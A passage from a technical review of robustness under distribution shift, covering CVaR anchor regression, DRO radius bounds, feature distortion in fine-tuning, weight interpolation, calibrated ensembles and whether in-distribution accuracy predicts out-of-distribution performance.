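Anchor regression measures past shifts by their mean square, which can understate rare large ones. Londschien gives an example with two inputs. The first input moves by 1 in either direction in 90 per cent of the data, and the second moves by 3 in the other 10 per cent. The shifts in each input have a mean square of 0.9, so the method protects against both equally. Protecting against the shift of 3, whose square is 9, requires a $\gamma$ of at least 10. That also protects against shifts of 3 in the first input, which has never moved by more than 1, and this reduces accuracy in the common environments.

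Londschien's alternative averages the squared mean residuals $\mu_e^2$ over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data instead of all of it. In finance, this average is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). With $\alpha=0.1$, the alternative covers the rare shift at $\gamma=1$.

A better-known approach, GroupDRO, minimises the largest total error in any environment. But total error is $\mu_e^2+\sigma_e^2$, so an environment can have the largest error because its labels are noisy. Suppose one hospital has a residual variance of 5 and no systematic error, and another has a residual variance of 1 and a squared mean residual of 3. GroupDRO concentrates on the first hospital, whose error of 5 may be impossible to reduce, even though a better model could remove the systematic error at the second. The CVaR version responds only to the squared mean residual, so it concentrates on the second hospital.

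Focusing on the worst environments increases variance, because the penalty depends on less data. If shifts follow a normal distribution, the new method is equivalent to ordinary anchor regression with a larger $\gamma$, and the extra variance brings no benefit.

Londschien trained models of New York taxi fares on about six million trips from July 2019, with the pickup zone as the anchor, and tested them on 202,790 trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. Lowering $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ together reduced the average error in the worst tenth of zones while the overall error stayed about the same. This held for linear models, boosted trees and neural networks. Londschien compared many settings on the April data, so it is unclear whether someone with only the July data could have chosen the right one.

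### The radius in distributionally robust optimisation

All these methods are forms of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the largest expected loss over a chosen set of distributions. Even ridge regression can be interpreted this way. Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that if independent measurement noise with variance up to $\lambda$ is added to each input at test time, the worst-case error is the training error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared coefficients.

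Anchor regression estimates the shape of its set of distributions from the training environments. A modeller with only one environment can instead protect against every distribution within some radius $r$ of the training distribution. This radius is often measured by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the data must move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, shifting every case by 2 in the same direction gives a Wasserstein distance of 2.

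Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derive a bound on the excess loss under a particular target. If the target is at a distance $\delta$ from the source, the bound is

$$L\,\max(\delta-r,0)+\Lambda_r+(J_S-J_T)+\text{sampling error}.$$

Here $L$ is the most any allowed model's loss can change when a case moves by one unit. The penalty $\Lambda_r$ is the largest increase in the ID-optimal model's loss within the radius, and $J_S$ and $J_T$ are the lowest achievable losses on source and target. A larger radius reduces the first term, which reaches zero at $r=\delta$, but increases the penalty. The proof requires bounded data and a loss with a limited slope, so it covers squared error only over a bounded range.

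The bound does not guarantee that a moderate radius will help. The penalty can be as large as $Lr$, which cancels the reduction in the first term exactly. An example from the same paper shows how this can happen. The label is always 1, the input $z$ is always 1 in training, and the model predicts $xz$ for some $x$ between 0 and 1. Ordinary training chooses $x=1$ and makes no errors on the source. The largest average absolute error within radius $r$ is

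$$1-x+xr.$$

For any radius below 1, DRO still chooses $x=1$, the same model as ordinary training. Above 1, its choice jumps to $x=0$, a model that ignores its input and has an error of 1 everywhere, including on the training data.

Li, Mao and colleagues also study how to set the radius from partial knowledge of the shift. If the modeller knows the size of the shift but not its direction, that size is the natural radius. If the modeller knows only the direction, they find that a different method, robust satisficing, can be preferable. The modeller sets an acceptable training loss, and the method minimises the rate at which the loss can exceed that level as the data move away from the source. Its bound can be tighter than DRO's when the modeller greatly underestimates the size of the shift.

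## Fine-tuned models and their pretrained starting points

Developers now seldom train an image or language model from scratch for a single task. Instead, they take a network pretrained on a large and varied dataset and fine-tune it, continuing its training on a smaller dataset for the task. The pretrained network may work fairly well on many distributions, but the new dataset covers only one. Fine-tuning usually lowers the error on that distribution, which counts as in-distribution here, but can raise it on others.

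### How fine-tuning distorts features

A network's last layer, or head, computes the output from features that the earlier layers extract from the input. To adapt the network, one can train only the head on the new data, a method called linear probing, or train every layer. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compare the two in a linear model with two layers,

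$$f(x)=v^\top Bx,$$

where the matrix $B$ turns the inputs into a smaller number of features and $v$ is the head. Pretraining supplies $B$, but the head is new and starts at zero or at random values. If the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $Y$ holds their labels, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $B$ is

$$\nabla_B=2\,v\,(XB^\top v-Y)^\top X.$$

Each row of this gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features along directions in the span of the training inputs and leaves them unchanged along orthogonal directions. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. It causes errors because the same head is applied to both the changed and the unchanged features.

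Suppose pretraining has produced one feature, $x_1+x_2$, and the correct answer is twice this feature. In the fine-tuning data, $x_2$ is always zero. Linear probing keeps this feature fixed and learns the multiplier 2, so its prediction, $2x_1+2x_2$, is correct everywhere. Full fine-tuning, starting from a multiplier of 0, changes both the multiplier and the feature. With very small steps, the squared weight on $x_1$ minus the squared multiplier stays at its starting value of 1, and a perfect fit requires the product of the weight and the multiplier to be 2. Training therefore ends with the feature $1.60x_1+x_2$ and a multiplier of 1.25, so the model predicts $2x_1+1.25x_2$. This prediction has no ID error, but if $x_2$ has a mean square of 1 at test, the smaller coefficient on $x_2$ adds 0.56 to the squared error.

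Stopping early would not help, because the multiplier rises steadily from 0 to 1.25 and is closest to 2 at the end. Averaging several fine-tuned models would not help much either, because nearly all of the error is bias. Any starting multiplier between −0.5 and 0.5 ends between 1.25 and 1.29. But if the multiplier starts at 2, the value found by linear probing, the model already fits the data and fine-tuning changes nothing.

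Kumar and colleagues prove a general lower bound for models with $k$ features, which holds at every moment of fine-tuning:

$$\sqrt{\text{OOD error}}\ \ge\ \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt k}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2}-\epsilon\right).$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}$ is the mean square of the test inputs in the direction where they vary least, and $w_\star$ holds the true coefficients. The angle $\theta$ is small when the pretrained features extend well outside the training directions. $\varphi$ measures how badly the head's starting values fit the task, and $\epsilon$ is the error in the pretrained features. As $\epsilon$ goes to zero, linear probing's OOD error becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's.

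The ranking can reverse when the features are poor. If the correct coefficient of $x_2$ in the example were below about 1.6, the fine-tuned model's coefficient would be closer to it than the linear probe's. Fine-tuning also has lower ID error when the features are imperfect, because it can correct them where it has data.

### Training the last layer first

The theory suggests training the head alone and then fine-tuning every layer from there. Kumar and colleagues compared this two-step method with fine-tuning and linear probing on ten shifts. They used image networks with several kinds of pretraining and chose the settings by ID validation accuracy. The table shows accuracy as ID/OOD for six of the shifts, along with the averages.

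| Training data → test data | Fine-tuning | Last layer only | Last layer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: sketches → photos, clip art, paintings | 84.5 / 55.5 | 89.4 / 79.7 | 91.6 / 80.7 |
| Living-17: some animal species → others | 97.1 / 77.8 | 96.5 / 82.2 | 97.8 / 82.6 |
| Entity-30: some kinds of object → others | 93.6 / 60.7 | 90.6 / 63.2 | 93.7 / 62.3 |
| Satellite images: North America → Africa, Europe | 56.5 / 32.0 | 49.1 / 36.6 | 51.8 / 36.8 |
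| CIFAR-10 → STL, a similar collection | 97.3 / 82.4 | 91.8 / 85.1 | 97.5 / 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1, a close replica | 97.3 / 92.3 | 91.8 / 82.7 | 97.5 / 93.5 |
| Average, all datasets | 85.1 / 59.3 | 82.9 / 66.2 | 85.7 / 68.9 |

The other four shifts start from ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Most of the average gap between fine-tuning and linear probing comes from three shifts. One is DomainNet. Another is a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, on which fine-tuning scored 52.4 per cent and linear probing 70.6. The third is a set of photographs that an earlier network had misclassified, on which the scores were 27.8 and 45.7 per cent. Fine-tuning did better than linear probing on CIFAR-10.1 and on a replica of the ImageNet test set, where the theory predicts little harm because the test images closely resemble the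 training images. It also did better on Living-17 when the pretrained features were worse, with an OOD accuracy of 71 per cent against 66.

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether fine-tuning had simply run too long. Even when they used OOD test labels to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning averaged only 61.3 per cent, against 67.1 for linear probing. The direct evidence for distortion is weaker. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by 0.0188 on average and those of OOD images by 0.0167. ID features moved more, as predicted, but in the linear model features outside the training directions do not move at all. Training the last layer first reduced both movements to about a twentieth of their size.

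### Interpolating between two sets of weights

Another approach is to fine-tune as usual and then move part of the way back. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, average the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1.$$

The method needs a pretrained network that can already do the task, so the experiments use CLIP, which was trained on images and captions from the web. CLIP can classify a picture without fine-tuning by choosing the class name that fits it best as a caption. The table gives accuracies on ImageNet (the fine-tuning data) and on five shifted versions of it.

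| CLIP model | ImageNet (%) | Average of five shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| Halfway back from that | 83.7 | 75.9 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Halfway back from that | 86.8 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning all layers gained 9.6 percentage points on ImageNet and lost 4.8 on the shifts. The halfway mixture was more accurate than either endpoint on both ImageNet and the shifts. On ImageNet and each of the five shifts, the accuracy curve between the endpoints lay on or above the straight line joining them. Using the test labels to choose the best $\alpha$ separately for each measure would have added only 0.3 points on ImageNet and 0.5 on the shifts. On six further shifts, the halfway mixture gained between 1.7 and 23.2 points over the fine-tuned model and lost at most 0.3 in-distribution.

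### Where interpolation is shrinkage

If only the last layer changes, the outputs are linear in the trained weights, so averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs:

$$f_\alpha(x)=f_0(x)+\alpha\,\big[f_1(x)-f_0(x)\big].$$

The mixture keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of the change due to fine-tuning. This is the same shrinkage as in the example of the shrunken mean, but toward the pretrained prediction instead of zero. If fine-tuning changes the prediction by $d$ on average, with variance $V$ across training sets, and the correct change is $t$, then the excess error is $(t-\alpha d)^2+\alpha^2V$, which has the same form as in that example.

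Let $d=2$ and $V=1$. The full change is correct on the source, so $t=2$ there, but the target needs only half of it.

| Fraction $\alpha$ | ID excess error | OOD excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| 0 (pretrained) | 4.00 | 1.00 |

Going from 1 to 0.8 lowers both source and target error because it removes variance that contributes to both. The two errors trade off only between 0.8, the best value for the source, and 0.4, the best for the target.

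A penalty on the squared distance from the pretrained weights is also a form of shrinkage, but its strength varies by direction. For a quadratic loss with curvature $h_i$ in direction $i$ and a penalty of $\frac{\delta}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$, *RoFt-Mol* (2025) derives

$$\tilde\theta_i=\frac{h_i}{h_i+\delta}\,\theta_{1,i}+\frac{\delta}{h_i+\delta}\,\theta_{0,i}.$$

With $\delta=1$, a direction with curvature 9 keeps 90 per cent of its change, and one with curvature 0.25 keeps 20 per cent. The penalty therefore gives the same result as a single $\alpha$ only if every direction that changed has the same curvature. *TRACER* (2026) shows that, without a penalty, fine-tuning a single linear layer completely replaces the pretrained weights in the directions the data cover and leaves them unchanged in the others.

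Shrinkage is only an analogy when all layers of a deep network change, because the outputs are no longer linear in the weights. Interpolation, like averaging the weights of separate networks, works only if both sets of weights lie in the same low-error region, and they don't always. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) found that a middle value of $\alpha$ was not near-optimal for its own fine-tuning method, and suggested that the weights may have left this region. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) proposed penalties toward pretrained weights and compared them to shrinkage, but noted that deep networks have no obvious "true parameters" to shrink toward.

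The analogy can be very accurate over short distances. *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining* (2026) applies shrinkage to the final weights of language-model pretraining runs. The theory predicts that the average improvement is a quadratic function of the shrinkage coefficient, and a quadratic fit explained at least 99.95 per cent of the variation in that improvement.

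Jang, Yun and Han (2024), in *Model Stock*, set the amount of shrinkage from the disagreement between two fine-tuned models. If $\theta$ is now the angle between the two models' changes from the pretrained weights, the average of the two keeps a fraction

$$\frac{2\cos\theta}{1+\cos\theta}$$

of its change. At 30 degrees this is 0.93, and at 80 degrees 0.30. If each model's change is a common part of squared length $M$ plus independent noise of squared length $V$, then $\cos\theta=M/(M+V)$ and the fraction equals $M/(M+V/2)$. This is the best ID multiplier for a mean of two observations. It corrects for variance and takes no account of a shift.

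The large OOD gains from interpolating between pretrained and fine-tuned weights probably came mostly from lower bias. Jang and colleagues averaged the weights of 50 fine-tuned models, which removes nearly all the variance between runs, but this raised OOD accuracy by only 2.5 points. Wortsman and colleagues gained 8.3 points by moving the fine-tuned weights halfway back to their pretrained values. The comparison is rough because Jang and colleagues used a smaller CLIP network than Wortsman and colleagues did.

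The best $\alpha$ also depends on how much ID accuracy one is willing to lose. *Losing the name before the box* (2026) studies an object detector that became worse at finding objects outside its fine-tuning vocabulary. The best share for the pretrained weights was 0.15 when accuracy on the fine-tuning task could drop by a quarter of a point, about 0.25 when it could drop by one point, and 0.36 when it could drop by five.

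### Calibrated ensembles

Interpolating weights requires two networks with the same architecture. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (Kumar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) instead combines the predictions of a standard model and a robust one, so their architectures can differ. The method first calibrates each model on ID validation data, rescaling its outputs until its average confidence equals its accuracy, and then averages the two models' class probabilities.

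Calibration matters because an overconfident model would dominate the average. Kumar, Ma and colleagues prove that adding the log-probabilities of two calibrated models is the most accurate way to combine them on ID data if the models draw on independent evidence and all classes are equally common. For example, with two classes, if one model gives a class a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.7, the odds multiply to about 9 to 1 in favor of that class.

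| Average accuracy (%) | ID | OOD, 11 natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 88.7 | 65.2 |
| Robust model | 86.8 | 72.3 |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3 | 74.5 |

The robust models included linear probes, CLIP without fine-tuning and networks trained to ignore misleading inputs. The ensemble did better than both models on average, but this depends on the shift. If the standard model relies on a cue that is missing from the target, its predictions have low confidence and the robust model's prediction determines the ensemble's. But the standard model makes wrong predictions with high confidence if the cue now indicates the wrong class. On three artificial shifts of this kind, the ensemble's OOD accuracy averaged about 75 per cent, compared with 61 for the standard model and 83 for the robust model.

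Choosing the ensemble weights to maximise ID accuracy gave an OOD accuracy of 72.1 per cent across all 14 shifts, against 74.7 for the calibrated ensemble, with similar ID accuracy. However, calibration on ID data did not make the models' confidence reliable on the target. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 1.6 percentage points on ID data to 11.3 on the target for the standard models, and from 2.3 to 6.8 for the robust ones. The method therefore does not guarantee that the more confident model is the better one.

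### Fine-tuned language models

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, using reward models, which score a language model's responses by how much people would prefer them. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on preference labels from a weaker model with 1 billion. Both models learned from HelpSteer3, a dataset of helpful responses. The table gives the larger model's accuracy minus the smaller one's, in percentage points, on new HelpSteer3 examples and on two other helpfulness datasets.

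| Method | HelpSteer3 (ID) | Anthropic Helpful (OOD) | UltraFeedback (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Interpolation with pretrained weights | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Penalty toward pretrained weights | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| Penalty toward pretrained features | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

Every method that kept the model closer to its starting point improved out-of-distribution accuracy, and all except interpolation also improved in-distribution accuracy. The last method limits feature distortion directly by penalising the squared difference between the final layer's features and those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model. Le and colleagues tried three penalties, and the weakest worked best on every dataset.

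The result did not hold for a Qwen model fine-tuned on HelpSteer3. On Anthropic Helpful, the model trained with the feature penalty scored 2.6 points below its weaker teacher, while ordinary fine-tuning roughly matched the teacher. The datasets differ in their annotators and labelling rules as well as their prompts, so part of the shift may be conditional, and preserving features cannot correct for a change in what annotators prefer.

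In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), training a language model on a judge's scores made it worse at extracting answers from a passage. Interpolation also reversed only part of this decline. Averaging the model's weights equally with its parent's reversed 41 per cent of the decline over four benchmarks, while distillation, which requires generating new training text, reversed 84 per cent. Moving the weights farther from the parent's increased the decline by another 36 per cent.

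Another option is to restrict what fine-tuning can change. *GAIN* (2026) adapted GPT-2 Large, an old and fairly small model, to English Wikipedia text. LoRA, a common method that adds small trainable matrices to the weights, raised the model's perplexity on German text by 18.1 per cent (higher perplexity means worse prediction). A method that could only rescale existing features raised it by 0.4 per cent, but adapted less to the Wikipedia text.

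### Improving both accuracies

Changing the network can also raise ID and OOD accuracy together. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, varied the simplicity bias of CLIP models, their tendency to fit simple functions. In two ResNets, they replaced the ReLU activation, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a smoother curve. This made the networks less sensitive to fine detail in an image than to its broad patterns. They then fine-tuned the networks on CIFAR-10 and iWildCam, a set of wildlife-camera photographs.

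| Network and training data | ID score, original → smoother | OOD score, original → smoother |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 (tested on CIFAR-10.1) | 96.0 → 96.7 | 90.2 → 92.3 |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 (tested on CIFAR-10.1) | 96.9 → 97.0 | 91.6 → 92.3 |
| ResNet-50, iWildCam | 42.5 → 46.2 | 27.4 → 27.0 |
| ResNet-101, iWildCam | 44.4 → 48.0 | 27.5 → 30.9 |

Both scores rose in three of the four cases, so OOD accuracy can improve without lowering ID accuracy. This can happen when the original setting lies outside the range between the ID and OOD optima, as in the shrinkage example, where the change moved the setting closer to both. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the table uses the smoothness with the best average of ID and OOD test scores.

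A stronger simplicity bias was not always better. A vision transformer, whose bias was already stronger than the ResNets', improved on both iWildCam scores when Chang and colleagues weakened that bias slightly. Smoothing also made the ResNet-50 more vulnerable to deliberate attack. At the setting that was best for the CIFAR shifts, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 images altered to cause mistakes fell from 41.2 to 26.6 per cent.

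## Whether in-distribution scores select the best model

Most of the methods described so far have a setting to choose, such as the strength of a penalty, the size of the model or how much of a fine-tuning change to keep. Developers usually choose it by accuracy on held-out source data, because they have no labels from the target. Whether this works depends more on whether the shift changes the ranking of the candidates than on how much it raises their error.

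### Higher error and a changed ranking

Take three invented models and two possible shifts.

| Model | ID error | OOD error, first shift | OOD error, second shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 11.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 1.5 | 11.5 | 2.0 |
| C | 2.0 | 12.0 | 2.5 |

The first shift adds 10 to every error. Model A's error is eleven times what it was, but A is still the best of the three, so choosing by ID error still selects the best model. A random label mean shift with no preferred direction also adds the same amount to every model's expected error. The second shift raises the average error only from 1.5 to 2.5, but A falls from first place to last. Choosing A by its ID error now gives an error 1.0 higher than choosing B, a difference that researchers call regret.

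Many studies report a rank correlation instead of regret. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two scores put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. In the example it is 1 for the first shift and −0.5 for the second.

### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known case for ID scores. The researchers trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to modern image networks. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution and on a shifted test set, then plotted one against the other. They rescaled both axes with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns an accuracy of 50 per cent into 0, 84 per cent into 1 and 98 per cent into 2. On this scale, the points fell close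 to a straight line for most of the shifts. The table gives the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line explains ($R^2$).

| Training data → test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.2, a close replica | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10, a similar collection | 456 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 → the same images with added fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-V2, a close replica | 219 | 0.996 |
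| Satellite images → later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras → new cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras → new cameras, trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

OOD accuracy was often well below ID accuracy but could be predicted from it. On CIFAR-10.2, changing a model's size, regularisation or training time, or training it on as little as 1 per cent of the data, shifted both accuracies but kept the model on the same line relating them. For shifts like these, the setting that best balances bias and variance on the source is also close to the best for the target.

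Miller and colleagues also reported several exceptions. The clearest was Camelyon17, in which models must detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data. Among models with 95 per cent ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50 per cent (chance level) to 95 per cent. The spread remained when they averaged each type of model over ten training runs, so random differences between runs don't fully explain it.

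Random noise added to CIFAR-10 images was another exception, with an $R^2$ of only 0.44. When the noise had the same pattern of variances and covariances as the images, $R^2$ rose to 0.93.

Pretraining can also put models on a different line. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on satellite images stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch. On the wildlife photographs, the pretrained networks followed a different line, and the strength of the weight penalty during fine-tuning also affected their position. ID scores can then rank models on the same line, but not models on different lines.

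### Why the points can form a line

Miller and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of two equally common classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$. The inputs in each class follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. A linear classifier with coefficients $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$, and its accuracy satisfies

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID accuracy})=\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

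Now let the shift change $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu+\beta u$, where $u$ is a random direction of length 1, and $\sigma$ to $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these into the same formula gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD accuracy})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID accuracy})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top u}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The first term is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier. The last fraction is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's coefficients and the random direction. In 100,000 dimensions this cosine is typically about 0.003, so the second term is close to zero. If $\alpha$ is 0.7 and $\gamma$ is 1, a classifier with an ID accuracy of 97.7 per cent has an OOD accuracy of 91.9 per cent, and one with an ID accuracy of 84.1 per cent has an OOD accuracy of 75.8 per cent. The shift lowers the accuracy of both classifiers but doesn't change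 which is more accurate.

The argument requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to the models. If $u$ points against features that some classifiers rely on more than others, the second term is no longer small and differs between models. Unequal variances can also break the linear relation. Adding the same amount of noise in every direction does the most harm to classifiers that rely on low-variance directions, and in this setting ridge regularisation improves robustness. Tripuraneni and colleagues' linear relation between ID and OOD squared error also requires a stable relation between inputs and labels.

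### When higher ID accuracy means lower OOD accuracy

A year later, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked more closely at Camelyon17. They took ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained from different random starts and retrained only the last layer of each for 1 to 10 passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy.

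The ID accuracies fell in a narrow range, so they also trained last layers in groups of 24, with a penalty that pushed each member of a group to rely on different features. These layers covered a much wider range of ID accuracies and made the inverse pattern obvious. In some networks, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell.

Four of five further datasets also showed inverse patterns, though not equally strong ones. The trade-off was clear when models classified research abstracts from a later period, and on Waterbirds, an artificial dataset in which the usual background of each kind of bird is reversed at test time. On a dataset of toxic comments, it was pronounced for fully fine-tuned networks and minimal when only the last layer was trained. On school portraits from different decades, it appeared only among the most accurate models. The fifth dataset, of hospital readmissions,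 showed a mostly positive relation. The results are scatter plots without a calculation of regret, so they show that the ranking can reverse but not how much an evaluator would lose.

A linear example based on theirs shows how a reversal arises. Suppose that a label $y$ equals a stable input $x$ plus noise of variance 1. A second input $z$ equals $y$ plus its own noise, which has a variance of 1 in training and 9 at test. If a model predicts $x+b(z-x)$, its expected squared error is

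$$(1-b)^2+b^2\times\text{variance of the noise in }z.$$

| Reliance on $z$ ($b$) | ID error | OOD error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.50 |

ID error falls until $b=0.5$, the best value for the source, but OOD error starts rising steeply after $b=0.1$. The ID-optimal model's OOD error is 1.6 higher than the lowest possible, all of it squared bias. Teney and colleagues describe the shifts they study as covariate shifts, but the mean label for a given pair of inputs changes in this example, which makes it a conditional shift in this report's terms.

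The table also illustrates their explanation for why earlier studies missed such patterns. Someone who compared only models with $b$ between 0 and 0.1 would see ID and OOD error fall together, and someone who trained every model until its ID error stopped falling would see only the last row. When Teney and colleagues kept just the ordinary Camelyon17 models trained for all ten passes and plotted the ten networks together, the inverse pattern disappeared. The points formed a vertical line, with similar ID accuracies and widely varying OOD accuracies, as in a large earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues that reported no trade-off. Adding more architectures does not necessarily widen the range, because different architectures often learn to rely on the same features.

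This criticism is strongest against studies that discard every model below the highest ID accuracy and then report no trade-off. It applies less to Miller and colleagues, who varied training time, regularisation and the amount of data on several shifts and still found a linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. An inverse pattern among one set of models also does not mean that the trade-off is unavoidable, because other methods that use extra knowledge of the Camelyon17 task beat both the best ID and the best OOD accuracy in Teney and colleagues' experiments.

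### Label noise and nuisance features

Mislabelled training data can turn the positive relation between ID and OOD accuracy into a negative one. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. They coloured each digit so that colour partly predicted the label, flipped some of the labels at random, and trained every network until it fitted all the training labels, including the wrong ones. The test digits had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. When few labels were flipped, ID and OOD accuracy rose together, but when many were flipped, networks with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy.

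A second experiment used more than 400 networks and satellite images in which the region partly predicted the label.

| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Relation of ID to OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Exact | Positive |
| Noisy, with probability 0.5 | Exact | Negative |
| Noisy, with probability 0.5 | Not exact | Positive but weaker |

The networks in the last row stopped training early, had stronger regularisation or were narrower. Label noise therefore harmed mainly the networks that memorised it.

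To memorise a wrong label, a model has to use features unrelated to the task, which Sanyal and colleagues call nuisance features. Each may have only a small weight, so it barely affects ID accuracy. Suppose a linear classifier gives a typical correct example a score of 2, where any positive score is right, and puts a weight of 0.1 on each of $k$ nuisance features. After a shift, each one moves by 0.5 on average in the direction that lowers the score, with a standard deviation of 1. If the moves are independent and normally distributed, the chance of a wrong prediction is about 1 per cent for $k=20$, 76 per cent for $k=50$ and 99.9 per cent for $k=100$. Sanyal and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the error that behaves the same way.

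When some labels are wrong, more training data can lower out-of-distribution accuracy. At a fixed rate of label noise, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels, and a model needs more nuisance features to memorise them. In simulations with a linear model, in-distribution accuracy improved as the dataset grew, while out-of-distribution accuracy fell.

The result holds only if the shift systematically moves features against the model's weights. If each of the 100 features were equally likely to move either way, their average moves would mostly cancel and typically change the score by about 0.5 instead of 5. Sanyal and colleagues argue that an exact right angle between the shift and the weights is very unlikely, and that a slight departure from one is enough. In Miller and colleagues' model, however, a random shift in many dimensions is so close to perpendicular to the weights that its effect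 is negligible. Which account fits depends on whether real shifts are related to the nuisance features a model has learned. The image experiments don't settle this, because Sanyal and colleagues built in the misleading correlations and added label noise at a far higher rate than in most datasets.

### Choosing without target data

Li, Gouk and Hospedales often chose a better penalty when they held out whole domains instead of random examples. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) tested a rule of this kind on datasets that had not been used to design it.

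For each target domain, the study compared 64 combinations of settings, such as learning rate, dropout and weight penalty, for the same pretrained image network. The baseline rule chose the combination with the highest accuracy on held-out images from all the source domains. For the alternative rule, the study retrained the network with each of the baseline's top 16 combinations, withholding one source domain at a time. This rule chose the combination whose average accuracy on the withheld domains, minus the standard deviation across them, was highest.

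Zaveri developed the rule on VLCS and OfficeHome, fixed it, and then applied it to 14 target domains from two other collections.

| Collection | Target domains | Average change in accuracy (points) | Better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 4 | +0.444 | 2 / 2 |
| SVIRO (car interiors) | 10 | −0.251 | 3 / 7 |
| Both, weighted equally | 14 | +0.097 | 5 / 9 |

The 95 per cent interval for the overall change runs from −0.685 to +0.960, so the rule brought no reliable gain, though a modest benefit or harm is possible. Individual results ranged from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.3. In all 14 cases the rule chose settings that scored better than the baseline's on the withheld source domains, but only five of them did better on the target.

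One possible reason is that the source domains differ from each other in different ways than they differ from the target. Another is that withholding a domain changes the model being tested. With three source domains, each trial model trains on two, while the final model trains on all three. Training noise also matters, because retraining with the same settings on Terra Incognita typically changed accuracy by about 2 points. The results from Li and colleagues and from Zaveri do not directly contradict each other, because Li and colleagues varied a single penalty over a very wide range, while Zaveri varied six settings at once and trained each network for only 200 steps.

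The study's development data also show why a high correlation can mislead. Zaveri measured the target accuracy of all 64 combinations on VLCS and OfficeHome.

| Score used for selection | Rank correlation, VLCS | Rank correlation, OfficeHome | Average regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from all source domains | 0.806 | 0.941 | 0.94 |
| Average over withheld domains | 0.668 | 0.980 | 2.06 |
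| The same minus the standard deviation | 0.524 | 0.969 | 1.16 |

Ordinary validation ranked the candidates well, but the one it selected scored almost a point below the best. The average over withheld domains had a higher rank correlation than the average minus the standard deviation on both collections, but also higher regret. A score that separates poor settings from good ones can have a high rank correlation even if it puts the few best in the wrong order.

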